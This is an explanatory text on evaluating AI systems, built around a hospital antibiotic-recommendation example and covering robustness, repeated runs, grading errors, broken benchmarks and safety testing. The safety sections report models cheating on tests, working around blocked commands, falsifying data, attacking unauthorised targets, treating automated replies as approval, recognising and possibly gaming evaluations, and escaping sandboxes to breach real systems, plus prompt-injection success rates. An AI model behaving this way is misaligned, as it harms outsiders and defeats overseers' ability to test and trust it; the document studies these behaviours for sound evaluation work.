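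Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a medical diagnosis agent illustrates the gap between narrow and open-ended tasks. Its specification calls for precise diagnoses and effective treatment, and its world model covers human physiology, disease and environmental factors, but no formal version of either is available. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic without further facts about human cells. They also recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup system ready.

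### Testing the antibiotic hybrid

The hospital's classifier with rule checks uses the same components on a much smaller scale. Its specification forbids dangerous combinations of drugs and patients, and its model of the patient is the recorded facts, which may be incomplete.

When the rules block a drug, the program recommends the next-best one, which may also be unsuitable. The classifier alone gave unsuitable recommendations to 29 of 1,000 patients. Suppose the rules block 40 recommendations, of which 20 were unsuitable and 20 were acceptable. The other 9 unsuitable recommendations still reach patients. If the next-best drug is unsuitable for 10 of the 40 patients, the total is 19. The hospital can discover this total only by testing the whole program.

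The hospital might also add a network that searches the notes for missing allergies. In the earlier hazard analysis, empty allergy fields lead to 0.4 dangerous recommendations per 1,000 patients. A network that finds 90% of the missing allergies would reduce this to 0.04. If it also raises a false alarm for 1% of the 980 patients without a severe allergy, about 10 of them would be denied penicillins unnecessarily.

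The hospital has to measure the network's 90% accuracy on charts with an empty allergy field. Nurses who leave the field empty may also write vaguer notes, so a test on complete records could overstate that accuracy.

If the hospital trains this network only on final prescriptions, the network may confuse penicillin allergy with kidney disease, as the chart reader did in an earlier example. To detect this, specialists should label the two conditions separately on a test sample that includes patients with only one of them. The hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes a rule. For example, a new rule might allow a reduced dose of a penicillin for patients with kidney disease. If the network mistakes an allergy for kidney disease, the program could then recommend that penicillin to an allergic patient.

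## Generative AI: robustness and reliability

The language-model version of the antibiotic program may recommend a different drug if a nurse words the notes differently, or if staff run it again on the same record. Its test results also depend on how well a person or another model grades its written answers.

### The system behind a score

Evaluators test a system that includes the model, the prompt, the sampling settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words), any tools, and the harness (the software that passes information between the model and the task). People usually attach the resulting score to the model's name.

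The harness alone can change a result dramatically. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, so the full results make a fairer comparison:

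| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better at no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores,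 but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* identifies this mistake in a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW, a technology news site, had itself published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

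The hospital should therefore test the language model inside the software it will install. If that software drops the oldest text from long records, it may remove a penicillin reaction from ten years ago, and a test on short records would not reveal this.

### Changes that preserve the meaning

An evaluator can test robustness by changing a task's wording, format, language or context in ways that leave the right answer the same. The most quoted result comes from Sclar and colleagues, who varied only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. For GPT-3.5, the largest gap was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was only 6.4. The median better reflects what a user would have noticed, and both models are now obsolete.

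Newer models are still sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested leading commercial and open-weight models on benchmark questions reworded or altered without changing their meaning. It then separated the variation in scores due to task difficulty from the variation due to the prompt. The changes reduced average performance by up to about 21%. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by roughly 2%. The variation in scores was large enough to reorder leaderboards.

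A single score hides this variation, so *The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes reporting the accuracy on the original wording along with the worst and best accuracy over a set of checked rewordings. The range needs a control because chance alone can produce a gap between the worst and best scores. Suppose the hospital's model gives acceptable advice to 90% of patients however staff word the request. If the hospital tried 20 wordings, each on a different 100 patients, the best and worst results would typically differ by about 11 points by chance. Testing every wording on the same patients reduces this noise. The hospital can measure the remaining noise by running the original wording 20 times on those patients and seeing how much the score varies.

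An agent's context includes the tools and data it works with. Rabanser and colleagues reordered data fields, changed date formats and renamed tool settings, and in a separate test made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models scored close to the maximum on both tests. Rewording the instructions, with five paraphrases per task, distinguished the models much more clearly. This is surprising, since a broken tool seems a bigger obstacle than a reworded instruction. The researchers caution that they tested only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice.

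Translation is harder to interpret as a robustness test, because a lower score may come from a translation error rather than the model. A bilingual specialist should check that the translated case still calls for the same drug.

Small changes to a prompt can affect classification as well as open-ended tasks. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites an analysis of 11 classification tasks in which an extra space or a polite phrase could change a model's prediction. The hospital can prevent some of this by keeping its own instructions constant and testing that exact text, but it can't control how nurses write in the same way. One may record "severe pen allergy", another "anaphylaxis with amoxicillin, 2014", and a third "stopped breathing after penicillin as a child". The test should include such variants in roughly the proportions found on the ward. It should not treat "penicillin: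 rash?" as equivalent, because a doubtful mild reaction may call for a different decision.

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing the exact prompt template, sampling settings, item order, number of prompt variants and method of combining the variants' scores. Without these details, another team can't tell whether a different result comes from the model or the test.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

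Evaluators often run a language model several times on each task and then summarise the runs in one of two very different ways. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that all *k* runs succeed, known as pass^k, is

pass^k = pᵏ

If a system has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is above 99.99%, while the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is about 43%. Pass@8 is relevant when a successful attempt can be identified, for example by a proof checker in mathematics. Users of an agent that issues a refund or changes a booking on every run need pass^8, because any failed run can affect them.

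These figures assume that every task is equally hard. An average of 90% can arise in other ways:

| Success rates behind the 90% average | At least one success in 8 | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | Over 99.9% | 58% |
| 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% never do | 90% | 90% |

When difficulty varies, putting the average into the formulas makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high. Evaluators should work out each measure task by task and then average. If a task has *c* successes in *n* runs, an unbiased estimate of its pass^k is the share of all possible selections of *k* runs that contain only successes:

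C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. With nine successes in ten runs, a selection of eight avoids the failure only 20% of the time, so the estimate is 20%. This is very noisy for one task, but the errors tend to cancel over many.

The simple formula is correct when each run is for a different patient. If the hospital draws eight different patients at random and runs the program once for each, the chance that all eight get an acceptable recommendation is 43% in every row of the table, because each new patient has a 90% chance whatever the mix of easy and hard cases. The formula can fail for repeated runs on one patient, because the case is just as easy or hard on every run.

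### Two years of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether better models are also more reliable, using 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests. Each model ran every task five times.

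Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents that had solved a task once often failed when they tried it again. They tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

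The researchers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero wherever the model allowed it, but results still varied. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly alter the result, and this order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference may change the next word the model produces, after which the rest of the reply can diverge. The hospital therefore can't assume that a temperature of zero will make its program repeatable.

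Other aspects of reliability improved. Recent models' stated confidence was better calibrated, and the most recent models broke fewer of the rules set for τ-bench, such as checking a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. On GAIA, however, confidence separated successes from failures no better than before, and in some of the newest models it did so less well.

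The consistency scores are slightly too high. A task that succeeds exactly half the time gets an average score of 0.2 from five runs, although its true score is 0. The larger limitation is that the study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. Given how much harnesses changed the ARC-AGI-3 scores, a different harness could considerably change some models' profiles. The finding that accuracy and reliability can improve at different rates is safer to rely on than any particular model's score.

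### Guessing and abstaining

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces false answers partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has little basis for getting one right if it appeared only once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, then by the paper's estimate a model at this stage should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but the usual way of grading models discourages this.

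Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so always guessing maximises its expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

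They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%. For 75%, the formula gives 3 points, although the paper's text lists 2.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two versions of the antibiotic language model are each used on 1,000 patients, and a referral counts as "I don't know".

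| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Referred | Accuracy | Score at t = 50% | Score at t = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious version | 760 | 40 | 200 | 76% | 720 | 640 |
| Guessing version | 840 | 160 | 0 | 84% | 680 | 360 |

The guessing version wins on accuracy, although it gives four times as many patients an unacceptable drug.

The arithmetic of guessing is indisputable, but it doesn't show how much benchmarks contribute to hallucination today. That depends on how strongly developers train their models towards high scores, and Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which changing the scoring made models more honest. They also acknowledge that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are crude categories. A reply can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. The hospital's scoring would need to reward useful questions, such as "has this patient ever reacted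 to amoxicillin?", and penalise referrals on a night shift without a doctor.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

Specialists can't read every reply in a large test, so evaluators often use a second language model to grade them. This grader sometimes fails good replies and sometimes passes bad ones. Its sensitivity is the share of good replies it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad replies it rejects.

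Suppose the grader passes 80% of the hospital's replies, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. If θ is the true share of good replies, the passes consist of 95% of the good replies and 30% of the bad ones:

0.80 = 0.95θ + 0.30(1 − θ)

Solving this gives θ = 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. In general,

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the grader.

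That uncertainty can be large. Suppose the grader passes 800 of 1,000 replies. Specialists estimate its error rates on another 260 replies, 200 good and 60 bad. The grader passes 190 of the good ones and rejects 42 of the bad ones. If the hospital ignored the grader's errors, it would report that 80% of replies were good, plus or minus 2.5 points. The asymptotic formula derived in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a corrected result of 77%, plus or minus about 7 points.

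If the 260 replies were a random sample, the specialists' verdicts alone would give 77%, plus or minus 5, and the hospital would do better to use those verdicts directly than to put them through the correction. The correction is more useful when the grader is accurate, or when the specialists' cases come from an earlier study and don't reflect the mix of good and bad replies on the ward.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that comparisons between models can be badly biased if the grader's error rates differ between the models but the evaluator applies one set of rates to both. Suppose the grader passes 80% of the replies from each of two models. It rejects 70% of the first model's bad replies but only 50% of the second's, because the second writes more persuasively. The true rates of good replies are then 77% and 67%, but applying the first model's error rates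 to both would put both at 77%. The bias grows as the grader's sensitivity and specificity fall. If they add up to 100%, the grader passes good and bad replies equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate.

### Broken tests and remembered answers

Programs can also grade a model's output. In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix a reported fault in real software, and hidden tests then check the fix. In 2024, engineers reviewed the problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

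OpenAI, which had created the Verified set, later examined 138 of its problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested.

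The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard problems selected for the audit, but it amounts to about 82 of the full 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved the rest would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for genuine improvement.

Some models could pass the unfair tests because of contamination, which means that test material, including answers, had entered their training data. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 correctly recalled it from the software's release notes. These examples prove that the models had been trained on some of the material,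 but not how many points each gained from it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) as broken. A review by software engineers, with five assigned to each task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

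If the engineers are right, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must pass many of the broken ones, since it fails only 19.7%. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. Other passes may come from lucky guesses or from memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

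Both audits concentrated on suspicious or difficult tasks, so they may have missed faults elsewhere, especially tests that pass bad solutions. OpenAI also has a stake in the results because it develops models under test. But it published examples for SWE-bench Verified that others can check, which makes the criticism of that benchmark more credible than a percentage alone would.

Faulty answer keys also distort measures of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The agents' confidence looked better calibrated on the remaining tasks, as expected, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

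The hospital's private records are less likely than published case reports to be in a model's training data. The hospital can reduce the risk further by testing on records of patients admitted after the model's training ended.

### Three answers from one set of runs

A model can also pass a sound test by breaking its rules. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

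The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as instructed, which is what most users need. It may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to pass the test by any means. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval became extremely wide.

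METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of Sol's capabilities, and the highest is far outside the range where it trusts its tasks. It also believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. An evaluator should therefore decide how to count rule-breaking before seeing the results, and report the results under the other counting methods if they differ this much.

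### Repeated runs of the antibiotic model

Suppose the hospital picks 200 patients at random and runs the language model eight times on each patient's record. Specialists grade all 1,600 replies without knowing which belong to the same patient.

| Patients | Acceptable replies out of 8 | Total acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 6 | 240 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 1,600 replies, 1,440 (90%) were acceptable. At least one reply was acceptable for 95% of patients. All eight were acceptable for 75%, whereas the simple formula would have predicted 43%.

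Replies about the same patient tend to succeed or fail together, like the grouped questions in Miller's reading test, so the hospital needs a clustered standard error. The evaluator subtracts the overall average s̄ from each reply's score s, which is 1 or 0, adds up the differences for each patient, and squares each patient's total before combining them:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ over patients [ Σ over replies (s − s̄) ]² )

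With *n* = 1,600, this gives a standard error of 1.6 points and a 95% margin of 3.2. Treating the replies as independent would give a margin of only 1.5. A single run on each of the 200 patients would give a margin of about 4.2, so the seven extra runs per patient made the average only a little more precise. If the hospital mainly wants a more precise average, it should test more patients. Grouping probably affects the original SWE-bench too, because its problems come from only 12 software projects.

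The repeated runs are more useful for identifying the kind of failure the hospital faces. For the 40 patients with mixed results, the hospital could run the program twice and refer the patient to a doctor when the two replies name different drugs. If the runs are independent, about 15 of the 40 would get one acceptable and one unacceptable reply, and would therefore be referred. Unacceptable recommendations would fall from 20 per 200 patients to 12 or 13 at most. Nearly all of the remaining ones would be for the ten patients whose replies were never acceptable. If the model names the same wrong drug every time, the two replies match and the check misses the error. Specialists need to read those ten cases and look for a common cause, such as an abbreviation that the model misreads.

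The hospital could save money by using the automated grader for the 1,600 replies, but the count of patients with eight acceptable replies would be badly wrong. If the grader passes 95% of good replies and its errors are independent, it would pass all eight replies for only 66% of the patients whose replies were all good. The correction for the average doesn't fix this count. Specialists should at least recheck the rejected replies of any patient with only one or two rejections, and a sample of the replies that the grader passed.

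## Generative AI: safety

The repeated runs show how often the antibiotic model gives acceptable advice, but not what it might do if it could act. If the hospital connects the model to its prescribing software so that it can prepare orders for a doctor to sign, evaluators have four questions to answer, each needing its own method.

| Question | Method | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do something dangerous? | Capability test | Could it issue an order without a signature? |
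| Does it tend to? | Behavioural test | Does it do so when the doctor is slow to reply? |
| Do its safeguards hold? | Red teaming | Can a determined person get an unsigned order past the checks? |
| What harm follows in use? | Human trial or incident data | Do more patients receive the wrong drug? |

A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. The model may be able to issue an unsigned order even if it never does so in a test. A weak safeguard matters little if the model can't do anything dangerous.

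In 2023, when most generative systems only produced text or images, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed three layers of evaluation in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, the first layer covers whether a system states falsehoods, the second whether its users are misled, and the third whether public knowledge and trust in shared media suffer. They considered capability tests essential but insufficient, because context determines whether a capability leads to harm. Their capability layer also included adversarial testing. Now that models act as agents, evaluators have more reason to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do and from what its safeguards prevent.

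### What a model can do

Evaluators use capability tests to find the most a model can achieve, so they usually switch off its safeguards and give it plenty of time and tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures hacking ability with 95 narrow tasks and with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must break into over many steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, but completed a 32-step range in only 2 of 10 attempts. A model that is good at the separate steps can evidently still fail at the whole attack.

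AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI announced that two such models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is above about 78% with 95% confidence, because 0.78¹² is about 5%. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

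These figures apply to one artificial network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main differences from a real one: nobody was watching for intruders, some standard protections were off, and the network was small. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, adds that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation.

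The result could also understate what the models can do. Better tools, a larger budget or a human helper might improve it, and AISI has found that raising the limit on computing changes the capability it measures. A success therefore proves that a model can do the task under the test's conditions, but a model that fails might still succeed under others. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved none of the firm's "Elite" challenges. That result reflects the tools and budget that Irregular used as well as the model's ability.

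### What a model tends to do

A behavioural test gives a model a chance to overstep and records how often it does so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several such tests. In one, a second model blocks a command as unsafe, and the agent can then stop, find a safer route or try to get round the refusal. In another, the agent meets a warning or an access restriction. For a third, OpenAI took the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and placed easier targets nearby that the agent was not authorised to attack.

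Outside evaluators ran two more tests. Apollo Research gave the models a chance to falsify data in a simulated research task. AISI tested whether the models would carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports AISI's results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
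|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted, forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified research data (Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better than Sol on the first four tests and much worse on the last. One possible reason is that completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model can complete more attacks without attempting more. Another is that the planted targets belonged to the test's own infrastructure, while AISI's were simulated outsiders. Anyone who saw only the third row would have been badly misled about the fifth. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero against two planted targets is limited evidence about other situations.

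A model's instructions also affect these rates. In simulated office work, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. After OpenAI added a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

To get closer to ordinary use, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had each model write a new one. An automated monitor then looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one case, Astra extracted a secret access key and used it to read private messages without asking. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags, so even rare behaviour matters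 when a model is widely used. The risk may be different for work done outside OpenAI.

### AISI's test in simulated networks

AISI based its supply-chain test on real incidents from earlier in 2026. It put Astra in a simulation of a difficult hacking exercise in which previous attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to every action, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity.

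In the results OpenAI published at launch, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet. When AISI reworded the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Most of the behaviour therefore depended on ambiguity in the instructions, but a clear rule didn't stop it completely.

AISI's fuller results, published on 28 September, gave rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with none for GPT-5.5. The difference between 12% and 29.2% probably reflects changes in the test, and neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

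Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is useful only if a person answers, so in the hospital an automatic "message received" must never count as a doctor's sign-off.

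The test allows a comparison between models under the same conditions, and it shows that Astra will sometimes attack outsiders while pursuing a task that wasn't meant to involve them. It doesn't establish how often this would happen in ordinary use, where safeguards are on and few people set hacking exercises. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have acted this way because it had noticed it was in a simulation. AISI also acknowledges that a test built from past incidents can miss new kinds of failure.

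### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. The model may then behave better than it would in real use because it expects to be graded, or worse because it believes the situation is not real.

Evidence that models recognise when they are being evaluated comes mainly from their chains of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour wasn't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model so often showed awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had only three days for its tests.

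The model showed less awareness of being tested in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, close to the 53% for all tasks. As another check on realism, a language model had to pick the genuine conversation from a pair. It chose Astra's replayed version 42.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

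Removing the runs in which a model mentions a test only partly solves the problem. Suppose the hospital's model issues two unsigned orders in 1,000 runs. If its reasoning mentions a test in 500 runs, and both orders came from the other 500, removing the first group raises the rate from 0.2% to 0.4%. But the model may have recognised most of the remaining runs as tests without mentioning it. If it recognised all but 50, the rate among those 50 could be as high as 4%, and the hospital would have no way to tell.

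This concern is growing because OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Written reasoning doesn't reliably show what caused a model's behaviour either, because a model can mention a test and then do what it would have done anyway. A better experiment would vary how realistic a scenario looks, keep everything else the same, and compare the model's behaviour.

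Realism is hard to achieve, though. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted software) had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite measures to hide them. Several evaluators also found in 2026 that connecting a test to the real world, the obvious way to make it realistic, can be risky.

### When tests reached real systems

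In July 2026, AI agents escaped from one of OpenAI's internal hacking evaluations and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and has since counted four such incidents. In each, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. After an initial automated scan of its past evaluations, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

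AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case in which the internet connection was deliberate. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

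By run, the counts are 9 of 43 for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't support an ordinary confidence interval because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used.

AISI gives several causes, including the agents' persistence and the difficulty of the task. An error in some of the instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope, although others overstepped with correct instructions. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks agents could attack, but AISI hadn't specifically told them to leave real people and outside systems alone. The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled classifiers. AISI partly concedes this, saying it had judged the risk acceptable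 for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

The incidents have clear implications for how to contain a test:

- Evaluators should block internet access unless they can justify it for the particular test. AISI has adopted this rule.
- They need monitoring that can stop a run. AISI's general security system noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.
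- They should confirm that the task has a permitted solution, since a near-impossible task may push an agent towards forbidden ones.
- They should clear away everything one run leaves behind before the next begins.
- They can't rely on instructions. Explicit wording reduced overstepping in AISI's later simulation to 2 in 500, which is still too many if each one could affect a stranger.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation is no protection, since Anthropic's models had been told they were in one. A model that attacks only when it thinks the target is fake may therefore attack a real one by mistake.

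Blocking internet access makes a range less like the environment an attacker would face. AISI accepted this when it ran the Zero Energy range offline. That range also had a configuration error, but the error made the result less informative rather than causing an attack on an outsider.

### Whether the safeguards hold

Developers add safeguards such as trained refusals, filters and monitors, and red teams try to defeat them. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. This rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because an attacker can keep trying. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds follows the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where *p* is now the attacker's chance of success on each attempt.

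Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's automated attacks that hid malicious instructions in material an agent reads, up from 96.23% for Sol. If each attack independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one in 1,000 attempts succeeded.

The security firm Gray Swan tested the same weakness with 1,810 selected attacks and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. The estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. How Astra would fare against a more patient attacker depends on how the successes are distributed:

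| Attempts per scenario | If all scenarios are equally weak | If 8.5% always fail and the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 8.5% |
| 15 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 45% | 8.5% |

Evaluators should therefore publish the rate at several numbers of attempts and describe the attacker. A fixed set of attacks that worked on last year's model will make a new one trained to resist them look safer than it is. OpenAI drew half of its fixed attacks from an automated attacker that it hadn't used in training, and also tested the model against attackers that adapt to its replies.

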